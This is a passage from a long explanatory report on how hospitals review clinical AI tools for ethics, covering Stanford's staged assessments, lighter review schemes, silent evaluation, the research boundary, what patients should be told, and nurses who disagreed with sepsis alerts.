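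One aim of the tool was to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who were not white men. The ethics reviewer noticed that, according to early data, most of the patients it would screen were white, and recommended that the design team calculate whether it would screen enough non-white patients to detect benefits or harms among them. The first-stage report noted that the answer was still unknown and recommended going ahead with planning. The second-stage report recommended a silent evaluation but did not include the calculation. An engineering executive and the manager whose department would pay for the tool approved that report.

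The hospital recorded the concern and proceeded. That may be defensible, since a silent evaluation harms nobody and could supply the missing numbers. However, the first-stage report listed only one next step, finding clinicians with time to do the work. The recommendation was not listed, so it could easily be forgotten.

The financial analysis projected that a large share of the hospital's margin would come from ankle tests on patients whom the tool had flagged wrongly, and warned that this might attract scrutiny from insurers. This may be the most serious ethical problem in the document, because the hospital would earn money from the tool's errors and so have less reason to raise the threshold. The ethics reviewer warned that predictions could lead to more procedures and higher costs, and wanted someone to track the harms, but did not connect this to the hospital's income.

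A broader set of interviews might have made the connection. The reviewer interviewed only the leaders of the design team, and the report acknowledges that it did not capture other people's views or look for most kinds of value conflict. HEAL-AI's current process is a clear improvement because it includes interviews with users and patients and a second reading by the patient panel.

### What Stanford approved

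The artery tool was one of the first six to go through the first stage.

| Tool | Patients a year | Finances | One ethical concern | Went ahead by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Most patients screened would be white | Yes |
| Improving inpatient records and billing codes | 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Could raise patients' bills | Yes |
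| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Self-sustaining | Unclear who would act on the scores | No |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | 2,700 | Needs outside support | No test in a clinical setting | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside support | Could favour patients who already seek more care | No |
| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | Needs outside support | Could reduce other patients' access to heart tracings | No |

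Two of the three self-sustaining tools went ahead, and none of the other three did. This suggests that finances influenced approval, but Callahan and colleagues write that a tool does not have to pay for itself to be approved, and six cases are too few to prove otherwise. They did not recommend the heart attack tool because it would help few patients for its cost. The cancer tool required full-time nurses for a small group, and the sepsis tool would have needed outside money to cover the cost of its errors. They do not explain why the calcium tool did not go ahead.

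None of those reasons concerned ethics. In its decisions up to that point, the committee accepted a tool's ethical problems if the hospital could monitor their effects or fix them by changing how staff worked. Ethics review at this stage therefore set conditions on tools more often than it stopped them. HEAL-AI now writes that its assessments sometimes help the hospital "say no", either because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits or because the benefits are too small to justify the investment. It doesn't name any tool the hospital refused, so an outsider cannot tell how often this happens or whether ethical concerns led to the refusals.

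The team's work has shifted toward ethics assessment as hospitals have adopted language models. When Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the simulation and the financial projection and assessed only the ethics, so that a pilot could begin. A 2026 paper by Char and colleagues describes ethics assessments of tools that draft nurses' end-of-shift notes or write visit notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. The team uses interviews to find problems that the hospital can fix before launch or, if it cannot fix them, monitor afterwards.

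Values might conflict over such notes. The nurse finishing a shift may want a quick draft, while the nurse starting one wants to know what changed overnight and cannot tell which line the software invented. Writing the note also gives the nurse a chance to think back over the shift, and a tool that saves this time may remove some of that thinking. Patients have a more direct interest in visit notes, because the software processes a private conversation.

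### Research or ordinary care

Stanford's assessment is a hospital requirement and does not replace review by an institutional review board (IRB). Because IRBs have authority only over research, hospitals have an incentive to deploy AI tools without studying them. A hospital probably needs IRB approval to test an alert on randomised wards, but probably doesn't need it to turn the alert on everywhere without measuring the results, even though this exposes patients to at least as much risk and nobody learns whether the alert worked.

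Stanford's third stage is close to this boundary. After a silent evaluation, the FURM team moves to what it calls a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the output and act on it, sometimes with patients assigned at random. The planning template has fields for the allocation method, the primary endpoint and registration on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies. A project with all of these closely resembles a clinical trial, even if its purpose is to decide what one hospital should do.

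Scholars disagree about how far clinical AI should be treated like research. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) cites one proposal to develop clinical AI in stages, as in clinical trials, and a reply that research rules are limited in how they address justice, equity and oversight. The argument for sending more tools to an IRB is that patients bear the risk of an unproven tool whatever the hospital's purpose. But IRBs were built for studies with a defined group of participants and an end date, and a hospital-wide alert has neither. Asking every inpatient to consent to the alert would be impractical, and review can delay a tool that would have helped.

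A hospital could decide whether an AI tool needs ethics review by its risk instead of its purpose. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) propose that a hospital first check whether there is a sound scientific case for the tool, then whether it can work in practice, and then how its harms compare with its benefits. The hospital would use these checks to classify the use as "experimental" if it departs significantly from current practice, "innovative" if it departs moderately, or "standard" if it adds no risk beyond what current practice already accepts. Experimental and innovative uses would need approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and further clinical studies. Standard uses could go straight into care with monitoring.

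Allen and colleagues' main example is an imaginary chatbot, Consent-GPT, that talks to patients before surgery and seeks their consent. They call it innovative. The hospital would need committee approval, the surgeon would at first review every consent, and a study would compare the chatbot with the usual conversation. Patients could choose a human instead.

The scheme multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimate, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. A harm with a probability of 10% and a severity of 20 scores 2 if confidence is 100%, and 4 if it is 50%. Giving uncertain harms more weight is sensibly cautious, but the formula for benefits is the same, so a benefit with 50% confidence would also count double, which is incautious. Allen and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs, so in practice the formula probably serves to organise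 a discussion, but a hospital still should not use it as written.

Allen and colleagues classify AI-written discharge summaries and diagnostic image analysis as standard use, which would exempt both from committee approval. This seems lenient for discharge summaries, because summarising tools have often invented or omitted details in other studies. The clinicians who want to introduce a tool would also lead the discussion of its risks.

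### The Brussels "practice study"

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built into its health record software. Doctors could ask it questions about a patient and get answers drawn from the record and the medical literature. The hospital's ethics committee classified the project as a "practice study", which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol.

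The hospital completed a data protection assessment, notified the Belgian medicines agency of the software as an in-house medical device, and had doctors test it before launch. The medical leadership then approved it. Griot and colleagues describe the assistant as optional and "non-interventional", meaning it was not supposed to change clinical decisions.

The pilot makes that description hard to accept. In one month, 28 doctors started 482 conversations, and 121 of them (25.1%) began with a request for possible diagnoses. The figure is approximate because the software sorted the conversations automatically, using only the title and the first message. In one case the assistant suggested tuberculosis, and the doctor commented, "Tuberculosis had not been considered. We will exclude it." The suggestion may have been excellent advice, but it was also an intervention because it changed what the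 doctor did next.

Doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, and 22 of those ratings were negative. They complained most often about omissions, and one doctor pointed out several mistakes in the assistant's calculation of a bleeding-risk score. Griot and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes, because that would have required a controlled study, which they considered inappropriate for a first deployment. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over five months in 2025.

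Under the scheme of Allen and colleagues, at least the part of the software that suggests diagnoses would probably count as innovative. The Brussels committee saw the project, so the difference lies in what the committee required. A comparative study would have shown whether doctors with the assistant reached better diagnoses than doctors without it. After five months and 14,910 conversations, the hospital knew that its staff used the tool but not whether patients were better off.

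### Where silent evaluation fits

Silent evaluation avoids much of this dispute because the tool's output cannot affect anyone's care. At Stanford, it comes after the first two stages and before staff see any alerts. The team checks whether the tool processes live data correctly, whether the data and output match expectations from past records, and whether the data or output changes during the test. Allen and colleagues compare silent evaluation to the laboratory and animal studies that precede a drug's first human trials.

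The comparison is helpful but understates the method's value. Animal studies provide only limited evidence of how a drug will work in people, whereas a silent evaluation uses the same patients and data as the live tool. Patients lose nothing except some privacy. Silent evaluation also prevents the self-fulfilling prophecies that worried the reviewer of Stanford's artery tool, because doctors don't see the predictions and so can't act on them.

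The order of the steps also matters, because reviewers need local figures on false alarms. The artery report included results from a month of silent running, so reviewers had at least some figures at the first stage. A hospital that holds its ethics review before any local test should probably revisit the main questions after testing.

During a silent evaluation, someone who reads the hidden output as it arrives may see a warning about a patient whom nobody is treating. The patient is no worse off than if the tool did not exist, but few clinicians would be comfortable ignoring the warning. The hospital should decide beforehand whether the person reading the output may tell staff about such warnings, even though doing so would spoil part of the test. A silent evaluation also cannot show whether staff would respond well to the output, because they never see it. Finding that out requires a live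 test, which raises the question of ethical approval again.

### Lighter reviews

Few hospitals could copy Stanford's process for every tool. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIR-AI, a faster process used at Advocate Health, a large American health system. A data scientist first answers ten screening questions, including whether the tool could cause more than minor harm, whether it supports diagnosis or treatment, and whether users will struggle to understand how it reached its output. If every answer is no, the tool is considered low risk and needs no further review. About half the tools screened so far have passed, including administrative and cybersecurity tools.

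The rest get an in-depth review, in which a single bad answer makes a tool high risk. This is a good design because several minor strengths could offset a serious problem in an average score. A high-risk tool goes to the AI governance committee, which can approve it under strict conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or reject it. FAIR-AI does not cover tools in IRB-approved studies that obtain informed consent for the use of AI, so it mainly applies to tools that research ethics review does not cover.

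The first version of the Epic sepsis alert would have failed the screen because it supported treatment decisions. There was no independent evidence of its performance before 2021, and under FAIR-AI a tool that still needs local validation counts as high risk. The committee might still have approved it, but only after seeing that the evidence was missing.

Bryan Health, a Nebraska health system, divides the review work among existing staff. As Joyce and colleagues describe it, a central group decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. If so, five smaller groups each answer 12 questions from their own field: clinical care, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analysis. The central group combines the answers into one risk profile for the team introducing the tool. In March 2026 Bryan was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch. Duke Health's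 oversight at that stage is much more developed.

Both reviews rely on staff answering set questions. Wells and colleagues interviewed patients while designing FAIR-AI, but patients do not take part in reviewing each new tool, and none of Bryan's five groups represents them. Stanford's process is slower mainly because it asks people outside the project what they think. That extra time would be wasted on software that detects spam, but it seems much more worthwhile for a tool that decides whose scan a radiologist reads first.

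### Cost and independence

In 2024 Stanford had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month. A full assessment has three stages, so the team could fully assess about four tools a year. That matched its aim of three to five launches a year, but a large hospital may receive far more proposals. Callahan and colleagues reply that connecting a single model to a hospital's work costs more than $200,000 by one estimate, so finding out early that a tool isn't worth having saves money.

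This is persuasive for a large health system but less so for a small hospital that gets its tools from its record vendor and has no ethicist. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that even their faster process takes considerable time and money, and suggest regional partnerships for smaller systems. According to Stanford's *Healthcare AI*, the HEAL-AI team is identifying categories of tools with similar ethical problems and plans to write a "playbook" for each. If these are shared, a small hospital reviewing an AI scribe could start from the known problems of scribes and ask only what is different about its own clinics.

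The objection about independence is harder to answer, because the people who decide at Stanford lead the organisation that would use the tool and, in some cases, profit from it. HEAL-AI also describes its role as coaching, which includes helping proposers make the strongest case for their tool. A coach can improve a project in ways that a distant committee cannot, but it is difficult to coach a team for a month and then recommend that the hospital reject its work. The panel of ethics experts provides some check on this, but publishing a list of refused tools, with reasons, would be a better check.

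Stanford is not unusual here. In FAIR-AI, the manager who requested the tool helps determine its risk level. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to have different teams introduce and oversee a tool where they can. The Mayo Clinic has a patient and community advisory board, a second board that judges whether a tool is ready for clinical use, and a council that advises leaders on ethics. The council also considers risks to the clinic's reputation, which often, but not always, coincide with risks to patients.

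Stroud and colleagues, who work at Mayo, raise the problem of "ethics washing", in which an organisation announces principles but does little to act on them. They note that funding for ethics research is small compared with investment in the technology, and they disclose their own professional stake in how their institution uses AI. A useful test is whether the ethics staff can point to a change they brought about. Stanford's published artery report meets this test only in part, because the hospital ran the silent evaluation but left the question about non-white patients open.

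### Institutional approval and public authorisation

Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* that even a cheap, careful and independent hospital review could be incomplete. Their example is software that sorts referrals by urgency. It may be accurate, legal and approved by the hospital, but somebody has decided what "urgent" means and therefore who waits longer. Accuracy cannot justify that choice. Liu and Liu call it an "unclaimed decision" if nobody takes responsibility for explaining it to the people it affects.

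Individual consent does not solve this, because a patient can refuse an AI scribe but cannot opt out of the effects of a queue that software has reordered. Liu and Liu therefore propose three minimum conditions for any tool with serious consequences: people must be able to find out that the hospital uses it, those affected must have a say before the hospital fixes its purpose and rules, and a named person or body outside the team running the tool must be able to trigger a formal review. They also pose five questions, and a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. The questions cover the tool's purpose, who benefits and who bears the burden, whether it excludes anyone, whether patients have a real choice or can challenge a decision, and whether the approval still holds as conditions change.

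One objection is that hospitals have always made such choices, including staffing levels, triage rules and visiting hours, without asking the public. It is not clear why software should be held to a higher standard. One answer is that a triage nurse can explain a decision and make an exception, while a threshold inside a vendor's product applies to everyone and few people know it exists. This is a reason to make important thresholds public. It is a weaker reason to let patient representatives pause a tool, as Liu and Liu propose for high-impact tools and tools that patients cannot avoid.

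Stanford partly meets the conditions. Its patient panel discusses how a tool should balance false alarms against missed cases, a choice that no one might otherwise take responsibility for. But the panel only advises, and if a pilot is already running, its views may come too late to affect the main decisions. Publishing a few sample reports also falls short of telling patients which tools the hospital uses. Stanford's monitoring template has a field for what would trigger a tool's retirement, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the project can start the process.

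Liu and Liu concede that their framework is untested. It could delay useful tools, tire out the patients who take part, and favour large organisations that can take on the extra work. For small hospitals, they suggest using an existing patient advisory group, interviewing a sample of patients, posting information on an existing web page and naming a safety officer to receive concerns. These steps are modest enough to try. The first condition is the easiest place to start, and it matters because patients cannot question a tool they don't know about.

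## What patients should be told about AI in their care

An American hospital may use AI to calculate a patient's sepsis score, write a summary in the record and draft replies in the patient portal without telling the patient. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025), published in JAMA, proposes a way for hospitals to decide whether to ask patients' permission for each tool, tell them about it, or do neither.

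### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The proposal starts from the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose "material" information, meaning whatever would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept care. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, courts in some American states instead ask what a reasonable physician would disclose in similar circumstances. By that standard, a doctor could probably stay silent about AI if most colleagues did too.

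Even the patient-centred test does not settle whether patients should be told about AI. Doctors have long used automatic readers of heart tracings, rule-based risk scores and online summaries of the medical literature without mentioning them, although all of them affect treatment. Mello, Char and Xu suggest that patients may react differently to AI. They cite surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. If many patients would think differently about care guided by AI, the information may be material.

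Courts have decided few cases on whether doctors must tell patients they use AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, although some newer statutes require notice. For most American hospitals, the JAMA proposal is therefore ethical guidance rather than a legal requirement.

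### Ask, tell or neither

*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation by Mello, sets out two questions for the hospital to answer about each tool. The first is how high the risk of physical harm is, given the tool, the chance that an error will reach the patient and the severity of the possible injury. The second is whether a patient who is told about the tool can do anything useful with that information, by opting out or by changing their behaviour in a way that serves their interests.

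Asking permission makes sense only if the patient can refuse. Mello's example is an AI scribe, and the slides include a sample consent form for it. A scribe is probably less dangerous than a sepsis alert, but a patient can easily refuse it because the doctor can write the note instead.

If a hospital discloses an AI tool, Mello recommends telling patients that it is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is. The hospital should also explain why it believes the tool improves care, how it monitors performance (including in subgroups of patients), and what choice patients have.

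The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises the argument that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. For tools that staff do not discuss with individual patients, Mello, Char and Xu want the hospital to be open about its use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it.

### Three tools under the two questions

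A sepsis alert carries a high risk of harm because a missed case can kill. A nurse can check a false alarm before anyone acts on it, but nobody catches a missed case unless staff are also looking for sepsis. Mello's slides include an invented patient, Mr. Park, whose hospital uses an alert called VitalSign. Nurses there used to screen every patient at the start of each shift. VitalSign does not flag Mr. Park, whose vital signs are unusual because of his other illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies of sepsis.

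Telling him about VitalSign might not have helped. He probably could not have opted out. He or his family might have called a nurse sooner if they had known that the ward relied on software, but a hospital should tell every surgical patient to call early anyway. The alert seems to fall between "tell" and "neither", so a notice in the admission papers and on the hospital's website would probably be enough.

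A language model that drafts replies to patients' messages is easier to place, and belongs under "tell". A wrong answer about a drug can do harm, and the clinician checking the draft may approve it too quickly. But a patient who knows that software wrote the draft can question an odd answer or phone the clinic, and telling them takes one sentence. Asking permission before every reply would use up much of the time that the draft saves.

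The proposal covers only tools with human oversight. Mello, Char and Xu left out autonomous AI because it was rare, according to a summary with the same title by Stanford Health Policy (2025). It has since become slightly more common. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians validating its actions only at first, as Mello describes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A hospital that asked the same two questions about such a tool would usually conclude that it should ask the patient's permission. No clinician would catch an error before it reached the patient, and the patient could normally choose to see a clinician instead.

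The sepsis alert shows a weakness in the scheme. Whether patients can refuse a tool depends partly on how the hospital sets it up, so a hospital that never offers an opt-out has less reason to tell patients about the tool. Patients could then be told more about a scribe than about software that can miss a fatal infection. General openness about AI helps, but if that means a list on a website, only patients who go looking are likely to find it.

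### Surveys of patients

The most widely cited survey is *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024). In summer 2023, they showed 2,021 American adults a video about medical AI and asked how true it was that "it is important that I am notified" about its use in their care. 62.7% chose "very true" and 4.8% chose "not at all true". The average was 3.39 on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with 3.15 on the same scale in an earlier survey about notification of the use of people's health information.

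People aged 60 or over cared more about being notified (3.57) than those under 30 (3.14), as did white respondents (3.46) compared with Black respondents (3.21). The result is clear, but the question made it easy to agree because it did not mention any drawbacks, such as a longer form or a shorter conversation with the doctor. It also treated all uses of AI alike, and "notified" could mean anything from a poster in the lobby to a talk at the bedside.

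Newer surveys have found similar results. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 313 patients of a San Francisco health system that serves many people on low incomes. Of these patients, 92% wanted to be told when clinicians used AI tools in their care, and 82% wanted a clinician to oversee the tools. About 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors, so patients who want to be told about AI do not necessarily object to it. Only 5% of the patients contacted replied, and they may have had stronger views than the rest.

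In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients said it was important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In discussion, though, some did not mind if they weren't told about AI that only scheduled appointments. One patient wanted to be told about AI that monitors devices in order to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

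Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family councils in a New Jersey health system and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale of 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI, but only 3.33 that they should be able to opt out. The sample was small and consisted of mostly well-educated volunteers, but the gap suggests that a hospital could satisfy many patients by telling them about its AI tools, even if it cannot let them refuse each one.

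Clinicians disagree more about whether patients need to know that AI is used in their care. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten said patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need to disclose the use of AI if a radiologist reviewed the result.

### What disclosure does to trust

Experiments can show how people react when they get what they say in surveys that they want. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues sent Duke University Health System's patient advisory committee invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, and 1,455 members responded. Either doctors or GPT-3.5, an early language model, had written the replies. The researchers labelled each reply as written by a doctor, labelled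 it as written by AI, or left it unlabelled, and they sometimes deliberately used a false label.

Respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed. The label had a smaller effect: satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when it named AI than when it named a doctor. With the AI label, 78% were still satisfied, compared with 82% with the doctor label.

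When asked which wording they liked best, a third of people chose "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", making it the most popular option. This wording would mislead patients if the software had written the whole draft and Dr. T. had only approved it.

Disclosing AI use had a clearer downside when people were choosing a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed made-up advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. The advertisements were identical except that some mentioned AI.

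| Average rating out of 5 | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

The differences are small, but even a doctor who used AI only for paperwork seemed less competent and less caring.

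*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) found a much larger effect among 1,762 American adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to see a doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI and 0.63 when it said the doctor used none. It fell to 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. The description may explain part of this effect. Participants knew almost nothing else about the doctor, and the example of AI was ChatGPT, which may have made them picture someone typing symptoms into a public chatbot.

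How the doctor uses the tool also affects trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when software only highlighted features in the images. When the software also suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00, although people were not significantly less willing to follow the advice.

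A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Trust in AI-suggested diagnoses averaged about 4.9 when the doctor looked at the suggestion together with the images, and about 5.4 when the doctor formed an opinion first. The participants averaged about 25 years old, so older patients may react differently. Still, the finding suggests that "I looked at your scan before I saw what the software suggested" is a better explanation for a doctor to give than "we use AI", provided that it is true. Working in that order may also reduce automation bias.

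All four studies used imaginary doctors or messages. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years might hardly react to the news, while a frightened patient in an emergency department might react more strongly than any survey respondent.

### The argument for consent, and the objection from ordinary tools

Some ethicists think doctors should always disclose AI that informs a decision. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, reviews their arguments and rejects them. Ursin and colleagues wrote that silence "may amount to a form of deceit". Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Patients can use that right only if they know about the AI. Ploug and Holm base the right on the rational concerns patients may have about AI's effect on society, such as a few companies coming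 to control diagnosis.

Another argument for telling patients is that the software may have values built into it. Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which prioritised treatments likely to extend life over those likely to preserve its quality. A patient who would choose a shorter, more comfortable life has good reason to want to know this. Hatherley replies that textbooks also contain values, and that a doctor who knows a tool's values can still discuss the options properly. This reply holds only if the doctor knows those values, which is doubtful when they are reflected in a threshold inside a vendor's product.

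The main objection to routine disclosure is that doctors never disclosed the other sources they rely on. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, whom Hatherley quotes, compares AI with articles in leading journals, the outcomes of a doctor's last 30 patients and vague memories of a medical school lecture. In a focus group for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use.

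Stein and colleagues answer that AI is harder to explain than these aids, its benefits are less consistently proven, it usually prompts an action, and it sends its output to clinicians who did not ask for it. These differences matter, but not all AI has these features, and some older tools do. The first version of the Epic sepsis alert worked much like older risk calculators, and it was troubling because it lacked independent testing. The decision to tell patients about a tool seems better based on the evidence behind it than on whether it is called AI.

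Stein and colleagues also argue that patients should be told because they say they want to know. Hatherley doubts that preferences can create a duty. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would not have to tell them. Hatherley also wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that people avoid doctors who use algorithms. Experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Chen and Cui have since found some. This aversion is probably unreasonable if the tool has been shown to improve care, but we would expect a reasonable patient to be cautious about an untested one.

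### Consent as a way to shift responsibility

Hatherley also argues that a duty to disclose could harm patients. A hospital that had told everyone about a badly tested tool could claim it had met its responsibility, and developers and regulators could use the same excuse. If a tool is too unreliable to use safely, the hospital should restrict or remove it.

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, similarly argue that a hospital should ask whether patients ought to have a choice about an AI tool only after it has established that the tool is safe, effective and fair. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, such as a surgeon cutting a patient open. But hospitals do not base their standards for sterile operating rooms on individual patients' permission, and Spector-Bagdady and London think they should treat the safety of AI the same way.

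This is a strong argument against relying on disclosure, but it gives hospitals little reason not to disclose, since they can test a tool and also tell patients about it. Telling patients may also add a check. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

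The disagreement is sharpest over tools that may not work. Cohen thinks the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest "where the physician lacks a good epistemic warrant", meaning a good reason to believe the AI's recommendation is correct. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know when a doctor lacks such a reason, but they object that a doctor with credible reason to think a tool is faulty should not be asking for consent to use it.

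Both points can be right, because an unproven tool is not necessarily a faulty one. A hospital may have no local evidence about a promising tool, and patients can reasonably consent to help test it. One member of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study in Northern Ireland, thought patients should have a choice while a hospital was still building confidence in a tool, but not after the tool was proven. If testing shows that the tool performs badly, the hospital should stop using it, even if patients have consented.

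Stein and colleagues propose disclosure for low-risk tools, a simple yes or no (which they call assent) for intermediate ones such as scribes, and full informed consent for high-risk ones. Low reliability is one factor that moves a tool into the consent group. Read literally, the framework would let a hospital keep an unreliable tool as long as patients signed consent forms, so it needs a minimum standard of reliability that consent cannot lower.

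### Whether to disclose error rates

If a hospital knows a tool's error rate, a patient might expect to be told it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a November 2026 review, lists the possibility of error among the things doctors should disclose when AI meaningfully influences care. Mello's list includes how the hospital monitors performance, but not an error rate. The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI* raises the harder question of whether truly informed consent would require comparing the software's error rate with a physician's.

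Patients need to know how care with an AI tool compares with care without it. In the 2021 validation at Michigan, the first version of the Epic sepsis alert missed 67% of sepsis cases. A patient who heard only this might reasonably want the alert turned off, but the same nurses would then be watching the same patients with fewer warnings. The patient needs to know how often staff recognise sepsis in time with the alert and without it, which the validation studies did not measure.

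A language model's average performance can also be misleading for a particular patient, who may have good reason to doubt a reassuring overall figure if their language or background was rare in the training data. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals disclose what they know about a model's performance in different groups.

A hospital could publish an AI tool's local error rates, with a comparison to care without the tool if one is available, and let clinicians explain them to patients who ask. If it has no local figures, it should say so. A reasonable patient might find the lack of local testing more informative than the error rates, and having to disclose it would put some pressure on the hospital to test the tool.

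### Refusing a tool that is built into the ward

A patient can decline an AI scribe with little trouble for anyone, but Spector-Bagdady and London point out that neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of a sepsis warning built into the electronic record. Staff might be able to hide one patient's alerts, but a nurse would then have to screen that patient by hand. This is especially hard on a ward that has stopped routine screening because the software does it.

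Temsah and colleagues think a patient's request that the hospital stop using AI on them, or stop sending their data to an outside company, deserves considerable weight. But they do not think refusing AI gives a patient the right to a complete separate service without it, which would take time and money from other patients. Hatherley agrees, and notes that such a service would become harder to provide as manufacturers build machine learning into ordinary scanners and heart monitors.

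When a patient objects to the use of AI, Temsah and colleagues advise the clinician to find out exactly what worries them. A patient who fears a data leak may accept software that runs inside the hospital. The clinician should then explain which uses staff can avoid, what the alternative would involve and whether it would be slower, and record what they agreed. Patients who refuse should not be punished or given worse care than the hospital could otherwise provide.

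Refusing an AI tool can be risky. Stein and colleagues imagine a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy for depression more effective. A patient may still decline it, as with other beneficial treatments, but only after a full discussion of the risks. Applied strictly, their rule would also require informed consent for many sepsis alerts, since an alert is at least moderately risky and refusing a good one could be dangerous. No hospital could have that conversation with every inpatient. It seems acceptable for a hospital to deny patients an opt-out from such an alert, but only if it has tested the alert properly, because patients who cannot refuse a tool depend entirely on the people who approved it.

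### After an error

Hospitals' existing duties to patients they have harmed apply whether a person or a computer made the mistake. In Britain, the General Medical Council expects doctors to tell the patient, explain fully and apologise (Yorston, 2019, *When something goes wrong in medical care*). A senior clinician should do this even if someone else was at fault. Miziara and Miziara (2025), in *Recognition of medical error*, report that patients want an explicit statement that an error occurred, as well as an apology. *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process*, an Irish study, reports that they do not always get one.

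If a false alert led to unnecessary antibiotics and the patient had a bad reaction, a full explanation would have to cover both the alert and why staff acted on it, because blaming the computer is not an apology. Stein and colleagues argue that doctors need not tell patients each time they override a tool, because patients expect doctors to use their own judgement. That is sensible when the doctor was right. But if a doctor dismissed a correct warning and the patient came to harm, the patient should be told about the dismissal because it is part of what happened.

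Missed cases are harder to explain, because staff may not know that the software played any part. A family told only that sepsis "developed quickly" would have no reason to ask about an alert that never came. With lawsuits in mind, Mello advises hospitals to keep records of a tool's inputs, outputs and versions, and of clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. Hospitals need the same records to tell the family truthfully what the tool calculated and when.

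Software can also repeat an error across many patients before anyone notices. If a faulty update stops an alert from firing for a month, no single doctor can find everyone affected, so the hospital should check the records of every patient the alert might have flagged and tell those who were harmed.

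## Nurses who disagreed with AI alerts

Nurses receive many of the alerts from clinical AI. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong may have to persuade a supervisor or find a doctor before ignoring it, even though hospitals usually say that AI only advises and clinicians decide. Two nurses gave journalists three accounts of such disagreements at two American hospitals. None of the journalists' reports cites patients' records or the text of a protocol, so the clinical details depend on what the nurses remember.

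### A dialysis patient in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis while Hart was still listening to the ambulance crew's report. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

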